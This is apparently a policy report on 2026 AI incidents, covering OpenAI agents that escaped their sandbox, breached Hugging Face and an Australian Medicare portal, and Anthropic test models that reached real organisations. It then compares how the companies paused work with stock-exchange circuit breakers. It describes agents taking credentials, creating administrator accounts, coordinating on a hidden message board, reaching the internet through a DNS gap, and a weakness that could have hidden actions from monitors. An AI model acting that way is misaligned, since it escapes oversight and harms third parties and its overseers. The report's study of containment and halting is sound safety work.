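| Wednesday 29 July | OpenAI finds and stops one more version | |

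Most of the time Hugging Face lost passed before it detected the attack. The blogger skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes the company's figure of roughly two and a half days with the agents inside, while Mexico Business News' *OpenAI AI Breached Four More Online Services* gives about three days before detection. The attack was fastest on Saturday 11 July, which accounts for 7,677 of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. By Monday the agents had administrator-level access to parts of the company's infrastructure and copies of four private code repositories.

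Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face as finding that the agents read only five customers' datasets, all apparently related to the tests, and some records of search queries.

The agents were working partly from a machine that a customer had rented from Modal, a cloud company, so on 13 July Hugging Face contacted Modal to have them locked out of it. Hugging Face also reported the attack to law enforcement and hired forensic specialists. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, says the company didn't know which model was behind the attack, or even whether it was a hosted model or an open-weight one. Hugging Face therefore had no particular developer to contact.

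It had also lost time when commercial models refused to process the attack data. Wijk and colleagues ran into similar blocks when they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the agents' records, and OpenAI lifted the blocks for them. A joint plan could arrange the same exemption in advance for named responders at other companies.

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer worried about its own data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this contact to 16 July, following OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. On either date, the companies were in touch at least three days before they saw the connection. Hugging Face's investigation found the network name of OpenAI's package store, though OpenAI doesn't say when. If Hugging Face had found it by the 17th, OpenAI could have recognised it as soon as Hugging Face mentioned it.

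OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face breach almost by accident. By 19 July the agents were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, which set off the alert. Responders at first saw no connection with Hugging Face. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside company, and called to have them revoked. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them and had also found the agents' account with that company. OpenAI might not have investigated until much later if the agents had not attacked its own systems.

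OpenAI then told Hugging Face the same day and the public the day after. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, who believed that OpenAI had "no malicious intent". Schneier thinks the breach would have caused an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. Hugging Face would then have depended on a foreign competitor to come forward. The planned incident channel between the US and China could carry such a disclosure.

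### Stopping the agents and checking that they had stopped

On 19 July, OpenAI's responders took five and a half hours after the alert to begin shutting down the agents. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had issued the alert. They also created an administrator account and completed one of their assigned tasks three minutes before the first shutdowns.

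The shutdown required a lot of manual cleanup. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and they disabled 311 parts of the package store that the agents had used for messages. Later that day, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and cut off most of the research environment's network access.

The cleanup was necessary because the danger could outlast the agents that caused it. Some of the agents active on 19 July ran on a different internal model. They found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the store and used them to regain administrator control. If OpenAI had stopped every agent on 13 July and started a new test the next week, the new agents could have found the same keys.

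OpenAI's first confirmation that nothing was running was wrong. By 23 July staff had locked up the weights and reported that all work with the research model's family had been shut down. On 25 July OpenAI stopped "all training and inference" related to the model, as well as models derived from it, but did not explain what had still been running. On 29 July it found another version, which had gone unnoticed because it handled little traffic.

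OpenAI's best evidence that the model has stopped is that it moved the weights to restricted storage, deleted the copies in their original locations and began encrypting the weights with new keys. A model can't run if nobody can load it, so this is more convincing than a list of jobs that staff believe they have ended. But it holds only if OpenAI found every copy, and the company describes no outside check of that.

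The biggest interruption to the attack may have been accidental. At about 01:30 on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at once, including the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process killed them but could not identify it, and OpenAI's report doesn't mention the event. The remaining agents kept going for another day and a half. If OpenAI doesn't know why the others stopped, it was not really in control of the ones that continued.

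### What OpenAI's procedures had assumed

OpenAI relied on the sandbox to contain its agents. The company assumed that agents without direct internet access could not get out, and treated the package store as a safe way to supply them with software. But many workloads shared one password for the store, and everything each workload did there was visible to the others. Once agents had taken over the store, no separate barrier reliably kept them from the internet.

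Monitoring had a similar gap. OpenAI already used AI systems to read the reasoning its models write out as they work, but mainly for its internal coding agents and much less for research tests. The alerts of 27 June and 19 July came from a tool that monitors networks and accounts. Such a tool can detect a program scanning a network, but not hundreds of agents planning together.

OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring of written reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly in their reasoning about what they were doing. But OpenAI made the calculation after it knew what to look for, and an earlier page doesn't guarantee a better decision. On 27 June, for example, the responders already knew about the message board and let the test continue.

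The procedures also didn't properly cover this kind of behaviour, which OpenAI concedes doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. An on-call security engineer might see the hacking as normal for a hacking test, while a specialist in model behaviour would probably be alarmed that agents were organising themselves on a secret board. The company now plans to decide which teams must take part and who has the authority to pause work.

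Weekends may have made things worse. The attack on Hugging Face began on a Saturday, 27 June was also a Saturday, and the alerts of 5 and 19 July both came on Sundays. Neither company blames weekend staffing, but Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. An exercise held on a weekday would not have tested how quickly alerts reach responders at the weekend.

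### What each company changed

Hugging Face closed the flaws that the agents had used, replaced the affected credentials and tightened the controls on its computing clusters. Mexico Business News reports that the company had to rebuild about a third of its infrastructure. Hugging Face advises other companies to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack, so that they can analyse the evidence without a provider's permission.

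OpenAI's most useful change for a future halt is a time limit on responding to alarms. Its monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of flagging worrying activity. If responders can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the work. On 19 July this would have meant a pause by about 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before agents began reading the stored secrets. The rule also makes pausing the default, so on 27 June responders would have needed a reason to let the test continue.

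OpenAI is also building tools to halt every test of a given type across the company, and to end a test automatically if nobody answers a page. It has tightened the sandbox and the network around it. Some of this work was still under development in late August, and the company has not published drill results showing how long a halt now takes. It later paused some of its training.

These changes are all internal. As of early October, the two companies don't appear to have announced a shared procedure, a standing contact or a joint exercise. OpenAI's planned protocol covers who decides about notifying affected parties "where appropriate", which leaves the timing open. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones. This would improve the records kept after an incident, but Hugging Face still wouldn't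 have known whom to call on 13 July.

### The Medicare portal

News of a second incident took much longer to reach the people affected. On 18 June OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and notified the Australian government on 10 September, with a hearing to follow in October.

The delay totaled 84 days. OpenAI took between 44 and 74 days to make the discovery, depending on when in August it did so, and the remaining 10 to 40 days to disclose it. OpenAI's report of 26 August doesn't mention Medicare, though the discovery may have come after that date.

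OpenAI called Hugging Face within a day of finding the stolen credentials. It needed Hugging Face's help to revoke them, and the attack was already public. The Medicare access, by contrast, was weeks old, and nobody outside OpenAI was asking about it. OpenAI may reasonably have wanted to establish the facts before contacting a government, but a first notice need only identify the system and the date and give a number to call. The Australian government could then have searched its own records while OpenAI kept investigating.

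### Which delays a joint plan could have shortened

An agreement between the companies would not have helped Hugging Face much in the first two days, when it needed to notice the intruder sooner and have someone awake to respond. OpenAI also made the decision of 27 June alone, and a better internal rule might have prevented the whole attack, which later cooperation could not have done.

A joint plan could have saved the most time in tracing the agents to OpenAI. Under such a plan, Hugging Face could have sent every frontier developer a list of the accounts and network addresses in its logs and asked them to search for matches within a day. If it had sent the list on 13 July, OpenAI might have recognised its own agents on the 14th, six days earlier than it did. That is the best case, because Hugging Face needed time to extract the details from thousands of actions. Sending the list with its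 public disclosure on the 16th would have saved about three days.

Either way, the warning would have come too late to protect Hugging Face, which had already locked the agents out. It would mostly have protected OpenAI, whose agents did serious damage inside its own infrastructure on the 19th, and any other company the agents might have tried next. This makes the arrangement harder to set up, because the company that compiles the list gets little from it on that occasion. That company would also have to send evidence to several developers, knowing that one of them may be responsible for the attack.

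The existing channels didn't fill this gap. Hugging Face was not a member of the Frontier Model Forum when its members signed their information-sharing agreement. CISA's playbook covers warnings of this kind, but neither OpenAI's report nor Hugging Face's disclosure mentions using it. Hugging Face did have a public blog, which OpenAI read within a day.

A plan could have reduced the delay in notification even more in the Medicare case, since by then OpenAI knew both the source and the victim. A 24-hour deadline for a first notice would have cut 9 to 39 days from that delay. It could not have shortened the six weeks or more before OpenAI noticed.

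If the two companies ever rehearse together, the exercise could start with a few unfamiliar addresses in Hugging Face's logs on a Saturday morning, and nobody at OpenAI should know that it has begun. It should not start with OpenAI discovering that its agents have escaped, because that would skip the week in which neither company knew whom to talk to.

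## The contractor's test failures and the pauses at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching the records of its own cyber tests for anything similar. By the next day it had found three cases in which its models had broken into real organisations. Both companies halted part of their own work that summer, and neither needed a host or a customer to carry out the halt. These were about the simplest halts a developer could face, but OpenAI restarted in August and had to stop again in September.

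### Irregular's test machines

All three of Anthropic's cases involved Irregular, a company that builds security tests for AI developers and helps run them. In each test, a model had to break into an invented company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the test machines were connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular that neither side had noticed.

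Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six involved in these incidents, four of them against the same organisation. In those four, the invented target shared its name with a real website, and the model took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In a different test, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems, one of them at a security company. The software was available for about an hour before the public registry's defences removed it. An unreleased research model broke into a company's web application and stopped once it identified the company as real.

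The earliest break-in happened in April, and nobody noticed for about three months. The two victims that Anthropic reached hadn't spotted the intrusions either. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a Texas congressman, objects that nothing in the company's account suggests its own systems would ever have caught the break-ins. That seems fair, since Anthropic watched some risky tests live but mostly checked a sample of records afterwards. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that its big security effort in the spring had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outsiders.

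Either company could have checked the connection before the tests began. Mengesha's proposed registry is meant to expose cases like this, where each side may be relying on the other.

### What a common notice would have changed

Anthropic had identified all three incidents by Friday 24 July. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on Monday 27 July and published its account on Thursday 30 July. Irregular was also involved in incidents at other developers. Meta disclosed its case on 5 August and Google around 19 September.

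Under a common procedure, Anthropic could have warned Irregular on 23 July, when Anthropic stopped its own tests, and Irregular could have warned every other client within hours. Irregular could have told them that machines they believed were isolated might be connected to the internet, and that they should stop their tests and check. The warning could have been brief, without naming the victims or describing what the models had done. Irregular was the natural sender because it knew who its clients were. But it also had an obvious commercial reason to keep quiet, so its contracts would have to require it to warn clients.

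Other developers would have learned of the problem about a week before Anthropic's post, which could matter a good deal if they were running thousands of tests a day. But the post named Irregular, so from 30 July the contractor's clients knew where to look, and Google's disclosure still came about seven weeks later. An earlier warning would have shortened that wait only slightly. A deadline for telling victims and the public would have shortened it more, although Google may have needed some of the time to investigate.

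If OpenAI had told other developers about the alert of 27 June, Anthropic could have started its search almost four weeks sooner. But OpenAI's staff let that test continue, so a rule requiring them to report serious incidents would not have led them to report the alert. The rule would have to cover any test that unexpectedly reaches the internet, even if nobody yet knows of any harm.

Such a low threshold would produce many messages. By late October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). If several developers sent warnings at that rate, someone would have to sort them, or the recipients would soon stop reading them.

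Anthropic has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to accept a set of rules:

- Cyber tests run without internet access by default, and the tester checks this before every evaluation.
- The tester first has the model itself try to escape, under close supervision and preferably inside a second sandbox.
- The tester confirms that the task can be solved, because agents stuck on impossible tasks look for other ways through, as OpenAI's did in July.
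- Limits take the form of instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", and not claims about the environment, which may be false.
- A monitor follows the model throughout, alerts a person if it goes out of bounds and ends the run.

These rules would probably have prevented the Irregular incidents. They don't oblige a tester that finds a fault to warn its other clients.

Isolation alone isn't enough, because some tests need the internet. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access. For such tests, Anthropic plans to work out with each tester whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that exceeds its limits.

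### How the two companies paused

Most of the halted work was reinforcement learning (RL) or testing. In RL, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. An RL environment is a task and the simulated setting where the model attempts it. The three main pauses compare as follows.

| | Anthropic, July and August | OpenAI, July and August | OpenAI, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Signs that models had reached the internet during tests | The Hugging Face breach, and evidence that a coming model might be exceptionally good at hacking | A model in training reached the internet |
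| What stopped | Cyber evaluations and higher-risk RL environments | RL on models meant for release, for two weeks, and the largest planned run until 28 August | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models |
| What continued | Lower-risk training and service to customers | Smaller training runs and evaluations, other research, and work on products | Apparently, service to customers |
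| Conditions for restarting | Live monitoring, stronger isolation and rules for outside testers | New isolation and monitoring requirements | Proof that the gap was closed, and further attempts to break out |
| Restart | Mostly by 31 August | In stages, with the largest run on 28 August | 1 October |

Neither company named the person or committee that ordered its summer pauses, so a supplier or regulator could not have learned from the announcements whom to call to ask for a halt or object to a restart.

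OpenAI had written down one of its triggers in advance. Its Preparedness Framework, a policy first published in 2023, requires stronger safeguards for a model that reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. Roughly, such a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra, which it was preparing to release, had reached this level, and that it would slow development until the safeguards were ready. A White House official said in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay. OpenAI acted on a suspicion, before the tests were finished, which is useful when the testing itself may be dangerous.

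The other OpenAI trigger was the breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI first stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the workloads one at a time and let each resume only when it met the new controls. The two-week pause in RL was an additional measure. OpenAI disclosed it on 18 August, after it had ended, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI didn't answer journalists' question about when the pause had begun, according to Shepparton News, so outsiders could not compare its timing with other events.

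OpenAI's exemptions were broad. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued. OpenAI had good reason to continue some of this work, because it needed small runs to test the new safeguards. It also gave safety research priority in moving to the new environments. But a model in an exempted run can still escape, so the safety of a pause with this many exceptions depends on the controls around the work that continues.

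On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its safeguards prevented the behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. The dates suggest that this pause was under way or had just ended when Axios published its report. However, Anthropic stopped only particular environments, whereas OpenAI stopped RL on its latest models for release.

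Anthropic resumed its cyber evaluations before it fully understood why its models had behaved as they did. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, the training meant to make a model act as its developer intends. By the end of August it had identified two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and recklessness, and was still investigating. Anthropic later concluded that its checks before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. Its first conditions for restarting mainly tested whether a model could escape the test environment and barely addressed whether it would try. That was defensible for an isolated test but riskier for one with internet access.

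Both companies had tried more selective restarts earlier in the year. In April Anthropic froze all changes to its RL environments for about a month after finding that it was producing them faster than it could check them. It flagged more than 10% of those in use and readmitted each only after repairs. Some flawed environments still got through, partly because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused its staff's access to a model built for long tasks. OpenAI restored limited access after turning the failures it had seen into new tests and starting to monitor the model's whole course of action. It published this account on 20 July, the day it discovered its agents' part in the Hugging Face breach.

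### What the September incident revealed

On 18 August OpenAI described network controls designed to stop a single compromised workload or service from opening a way to the internet by itself. It restarted its largest RL run on 28 August, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explained that the new safety and security requirements were in place. The company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

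Then, on Sunday 20 September, a model in training reached the internet through a single gap in the filtering of the domain name system (DNS), which computers use to look up internet addresses. The model had been told to identify the author of a blog post from a stored copy of the web, a task unrelated to hacking. When its searches failed, it found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), which reproduces OpenAI's explanation, mentions no damage. But the August design was supposed to keep a single weakness from letting a model reach the internet.

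OpenAI's monitoring had improved a great deal since July. It flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The system should have halted the run automatically but didn't, which left staff confused about whether the run was supposed to stop. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

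Under OpenAI's new rule, responders pause work unless they can dismiss an alert within 30 minutes. An unexpected internet connection seems a clear case for this rule, but the halt took about five times as long as the rule allows. That was still less than half the delay of 19 July. A live drill could have exposed the problem with little effort. Someone could have staged a harmless breach in a small training run, watched the automatic stop fail and asked the person on duty what they would do next.

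OpenAI abandoned the model involved, even though its training had already penalised this kind of behaviour correctly. It also paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. OpenAI announced the conditions for a restart together with the pause, which was an improvement on August. Before restarting, it would have to confirm that the gap was closed and do more red-teaming (deliberate attempts to break its own defences). Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient.

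### GPT-6.1 Astra

A few days later, on 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had also held back a finished model, dropping its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

At the beginning of the month, OpenAI had praised the original Astra for this same quality. It set a trap for its models, using the hardest tasks from the test that led to the Hugging Face breach, to see whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted such attacks in 56% of these tests, while Astra attempted none. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. The trouble with 6.1 suggests that a good result for one version is weak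 evidence about the next, so developers should repeat the tests for each version instead of carrying over the old approval.

On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still cited GPT-6.1 Astra as a model the company was holding back. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by its own staff, and another before it reaches customers. An internal Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

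### Safety cases as conditions for a restart

OpenAI had been relying on what it called a safety case for the run that failed in September. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. Whoever writes a safety case starts with an overall claim, breaks it into smaller claims and supplies evidence for each.

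For a training run, the overall claim might be that the model won't harm anyone outside the company. The company could support that claim by arguing that the model can't reach the internet, that monitors will notice if it does, and that someone or something will then stop it in time. OpenAI has explained that its case assumed the first two. The model did reach the internet, so the first assumption was false, but the monitors did notice. The stop also failed, and OpenAI's summary of its assumptions doesn't mention stopping. Laying out the argument this way makes it easier to see what to test before restarting, because closing the DNS gap would repair only the first claim.

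On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents of this kind before continuing any frontier RL run. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because models behave in more complex ways with each new level of ability and the documents can't yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

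The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three main elements of the proposal: alignment training, containment and monitoring. Developers would clean up training tasks that reward cheating, and limit how often a model may recognise that it is being tested before work has to stop. They would use the models they are training to attack their own sandboxes, and test every service a model could reach, including the stored copy of the web. They would keep records of each agent's activity that nobody can alter. A serious alert would reach someone on call and pause the run automatically, as should have happened on 20 September.

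Rare failures are hard to find by watching trial runs, which limits the evidence those runs can provide for a safety case. Anthropic had six bad runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. If such failures were spread evenly, a trial of 1,000 runs before a restart would have only about a 4% chance of producing at least one, and raising the chance to 95% would take around 70,000 runs. Anthropic's failures were concentrated in three badly configured tests, so an engineer who checked whether those machines could reach the internet might have found the fault in minutes. A good safety case would rely on direct checks like this wherever possible.

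Somebody also has to judge whether the argument is good enough. A British nuclear operator has to satisfy a regulator, whereas OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and board committee are part of the organisation whose training is paused. OpenAI's guidelines also cover only RL training, not deployment, so they wouldn't help a cloud company decide when to bring a model back after a halt.

### The restart of 1 October

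OpenAI resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, three days after publishing the guidelines. It announced this on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The company says the pause lasted 11 days, which implies that it began on 20 September. On that day OpenAI had stopped only the affected run. It decided on the wider pause later, so most of the halted work was probably idle for less than 11 days.

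The main evidence for restarting came from tests in which OpenAI had its own agents try to break out of the research environment. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. After July, the company had cut most of the environment's outside connections but kept some to services for measurements, logs and identity checks. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found weaknesses in almost all of these services. The September gap was therefore one of many, and OpenAI might have found the others in August if it had attacked its defences as hard before the first restart.

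OpenAI patched the software, tightened the network and decided to train its frontier models without internet access for now. It also improved its monitoring and its systems for shutting down a run. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's conclusion that the exercise found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This is a lower standard than finding no route at all. It is reasonable if the monitors work and someone stops the run promptly, but stopping the run was the slowest step in September, and press accounts of the restart don't give a new time for it.

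The exercise also revealed a flaw in Brotli, a compression tool that many other companies use. Brotli's developers had fixed the error in February without realising that it was a security problem, and had not released a new version. They released updates after OpenAI told them. Other AI companies may well have been training models on systems with the same flaw, so a company that attacks its own defences during a pause may discover something its competitors need to know before they resume training.

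Outsiders have checked some of OpenAI's defences, but apparently not the repairs on which the restart depended. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research reported on a pilot review from earlier in the year. They had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. Anthropic also planned an independent review of its incidents by METR, but resumed most of its work before the review took place. The embedded evaluators that both companies promised in September could test the repairs before the next restart, if the companies wait for the results.

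## The trading halt shared by United States stock exchanges

United States stock exchanges compete for the same trades, but they all stop trading together when share prices fall sharply. They first used this halt, called the market-wide circuit breaker, in October 1997 and used it four times in March 2020. They rehearse it several times a year. Their software carries out the halt within seconds, without human approval. By comparison, OpenAI's staff needed about two and a half hours to stop one of their own training runs in September 2026.

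### Triggers and index values

The circuit breaker follows the S&P 500, an index of the share prices of about 500 large American companies. The breaker has three levels, each measured as a fall from the index's previous daily close. Normal trading runs from 9.30 a.m. to 4 p.m. Eastern time.

| Level | Fall in the index | Halt before 3.25 p.m. | Halt from 3.25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | At least 15 minutes | None |
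| 2 | 13% | At least 15 minutes | None |
| 3 | 20% | Rest of the day | Rest of the day |

Levels 1 and 2 can each stop trading only once a day. They don't apply late in the afternoon because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the exchanges, wants the market to close in an orderly way at 4 p.m.

On 11 March 2020 the index closed at 2,741.38. Multiplying that by 0.93, 0.87 and 0.80 gives the next day's triggers of 2,549.48, 2,385.00 and 2,193.10, which People's Pundit Daily (2020) listed. The index fell through 2,549.48 at 9.35 a.m. and trading stopped for 15 minutes. Another 7% fall after the reopening would not in itself have caused a second halt, because the next trigger was 2,385.00. The index fell only to about 2,479, so trading continued. A fall to 2,385.00 would have stopped trading again only if it had happened before 3.25 p.m.

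### From the index to the exchanges

S&P Dow Jones Indices, a private company, calculates the index separately at data centres in New Jersey, Chicago and London. The exchange company Cboe passes the values to a securities information processor, a central system that collects prices from every exchange and broadcasts them to the whole market. The market has two of these processors, which cover different groups of shares. According to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), one of them calculates the three triggers before the market opens, then checks a new index value every second from 9.30 a.m. When the index crosses a trigger, both processors broadcast a breach message.

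A company lists its shares on one exchange, though rival exchanges trade them too. The breach message goes to everyone as a warning, but the listing exchange halts the shares. Cboe's *U.S. Market Wide Circuit Breaker FAQ* (2025) describes how Cboe's listing exchange halts each share listed there as soon as the breach message arrives and sends a separate halt message for each one. Options markets, which trade contracts tied to share prices, must also stop trading.

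The exchanges and the SEC decided in advance how large a market fall justifies a halt, so nobody has to decide on the day. This avoids the kind of argument that Anthropic and the government had by telephone on 12 June 2026.

Reopening takes longer than halting and leaves more room for judgment. Each listing exchange collects orders during the halt and holds an auction to find a fair starting price. On the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), a firm responsible for trading in a share can run its auction by hand, so the auction may not finish exactly on time (NYSE, *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ*, 2024). On NYSE Arca, a sister exchange, software runs the auction. If the price falls outside a permitted range, the software widens the range and tries again five minutes later. Other exchanges wait for the listing exchange to reopen a share before they trade it again. If the share hasn't reopened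 by 3.50 p.m., it doesn't trade until the closing auction.

There is also a fallback if the listing exchange doesn't reopen. FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body, oversees trades made outside the exchanges. CTA Plan's *SIP Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Overview*, a guide from the operators of one processor, explains that FINRA can let these trades resume if the listing exchange is more than 15 minutes late and another exchange has already resumed trading. A joint plan for AI would need a similar fallback for a host waiting for a developer's restart message when the developer's own systems have failed.

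### Keeping the rules the same

Each exchange writes the same circuit-breaker provisions into its own rules and must get the SEC's approval to change them. In 2012 the SEC approved matching changes from 15 exchanges and FINRA in one order. When the rules came up for renewal ten years later, MIAX (2022), a rival of the NYSE, filed the same triggers and times in nearly the same words. An exchange that would rather stay open during a halt and take its competitors' business would break its own rules by doing so.

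Arranging matching rules across exchanges can be slow. The exchanges have also been working on common procedures for other halts, such as those that follow a technical fault. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) lists similar filings that individual exchanges made from December 2022 into 2025.

The exchanges have had to revise the triggers a good deal. After the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% on 19 October 1987, they agreed to halt trading after a fall of 250 points and again at 400, which were falls of about 12% and 19% when the rules began in 1988. By July 1996 share prices had risen so much that the same falls were only 4.5% and 7%. The exchanges raised the triggers to 350 and 550 points in early 1997, but that October they halted trading after a fall of just 4.54%. The market had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945, and the industry concluded that such a fall didn't justify a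 halt.

The exchanges then switched to percentage triggers of 10%, 20% and 30%. These turned out to be too high. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, the Dow fell about 9% and recovered within minutes, without reaching the first trigger. The present levels date from 2012.

AI triggers can go out of date in the same way. As computing gets cheaper, the cost of developing an equally capable model may fall below the AI Kill Switch Act's $100 million threshold, leaving the model outside the law. A regulator could adjust the threshold every year, much as the exchanges recalculate their triggers every morning.

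### Compulsory tests and reviews

The SEC made the 2012 rules permanent in March 2022, in *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022). It had questioned the NYSE's first version because the exchange wanted its members to take part in tests but had not committed to taking part itself. That version also lacked a continuing check on whether the design still suited the market. The NYSE added both the commitment and the check.

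The exchange must now join every industry-wide test. Certain trading firms must join at least one a year. These are firms that the exchange designates under Regulation SCI, a set of SEC rules on the reliability of market systems, and any other member may join voluntarily. Afterwards each designated firm must attest that it can do, or has tried to do, four things:

- receive and process the halt messages;
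- receive and process the messages that end the halt;
- receive and process the related market data;
- send orders after a Level 1 or Level 2 halt as it normally would.

A firm that couldn't process a message must tell the exchange which one and, if it knows, why. The exchange keeps these records, and the SEC can inspect them. The wording is fairly lenient, since a firm that tries to process a message and fails has still met its duty, but the failure is at least recorded.

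OPRA (2025), which distributes options prices, announced four Saturday tests for 2026, on 11 April, 25 July, 12 September (which includes Level 3) and 5 December. NYSE Regulation reminded members of the April date and their yearly testing duty in a memo, *Testing Opportunity for Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Mechanism* (2026). According to its *Updated Test Schedule* (2026), the Texas Stock Exchange changed the hours of its own weekend test in July so that firms could take part in both. Because OPRA published the dates months ahead, these tests show whether the software works but not how staff react to a surprise.

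Preparing for a test can itself expose faults. Before a rehearsal on 8 June 2019, the exchanges discovered that they planned to reopen differently on the day after a Level 3 halt. An early edition of the CTA Plan guide shows Nasdaq starting at 4 a.m., while the NYSE's exchanges would wait until 9.30 a.m. One processor would also have rejected the official closing prices on the day of the halt. By March 2020 the exchanges had agreed to open at their usual times, and the processor's operators had corrected its fault. An industry-wide test in September 2020 confirmed that the new opening procedure worked. As of 2022 the index had not fallen 20% in a day under the present rules, so no real Level 3 halt could have exposed the faults or tested the new procedure.

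The rules also require a working group of exchanges and industry advisers to analyse every real halt and report to the SEC within six months. The group must also review any fall of more than 5%, even if trading never stopped, and any change to an exchange's reopening process, but in these cases it only has to write a report if it recommends a change. A similar duty could require AI developers to review near misses and early warnings, such as OpenAI's alert of 27 June 2026.

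### Four halts in ten days

As fear of COVID-19 spread in March 2020, the index reached the Level 1 trigger on four days.

| Date | Trading stopped | Auctions began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | 9:49:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | 9:50:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | 9:45:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
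| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | 1:11:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

In late 2019 the SEC's staff asked for a task force on the circuit breaker, so people from the exchanges and trading firms were already meeting when the halts began. In September 2020 the SEC asked for a fuller study, and the working group was formed to write it, with advisers from six financial firms, including BlackRock and Citadel Securities.

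The working group found that the exchanges had promptly halted trading in all of their shares and funds, which number more than 9,000. On each of the four days, the NYSE opened a conference call before the index reached the trigger and kept exchanges and regulators on the line until every share was trading again. All S&P 500 shares reopened within 15 minutes of the end of the halt.

Other markets were slower. About 5,000 options trades went through after the halts had begun, nearly all on Nasdaq's options exchanges, and the exchanges cancelled them. CME, the Chicago exchange that trades futures on the S&P 500, didn't receive the processors' messages. Its staff listened to the conference call and stopped trading by hand, about a minute late each time. About 4,400 contracts traded in those minutes, and CME let the trades stand. A different regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission,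 oversees CME, so the weakest part of the halt was outside the SEC's system.

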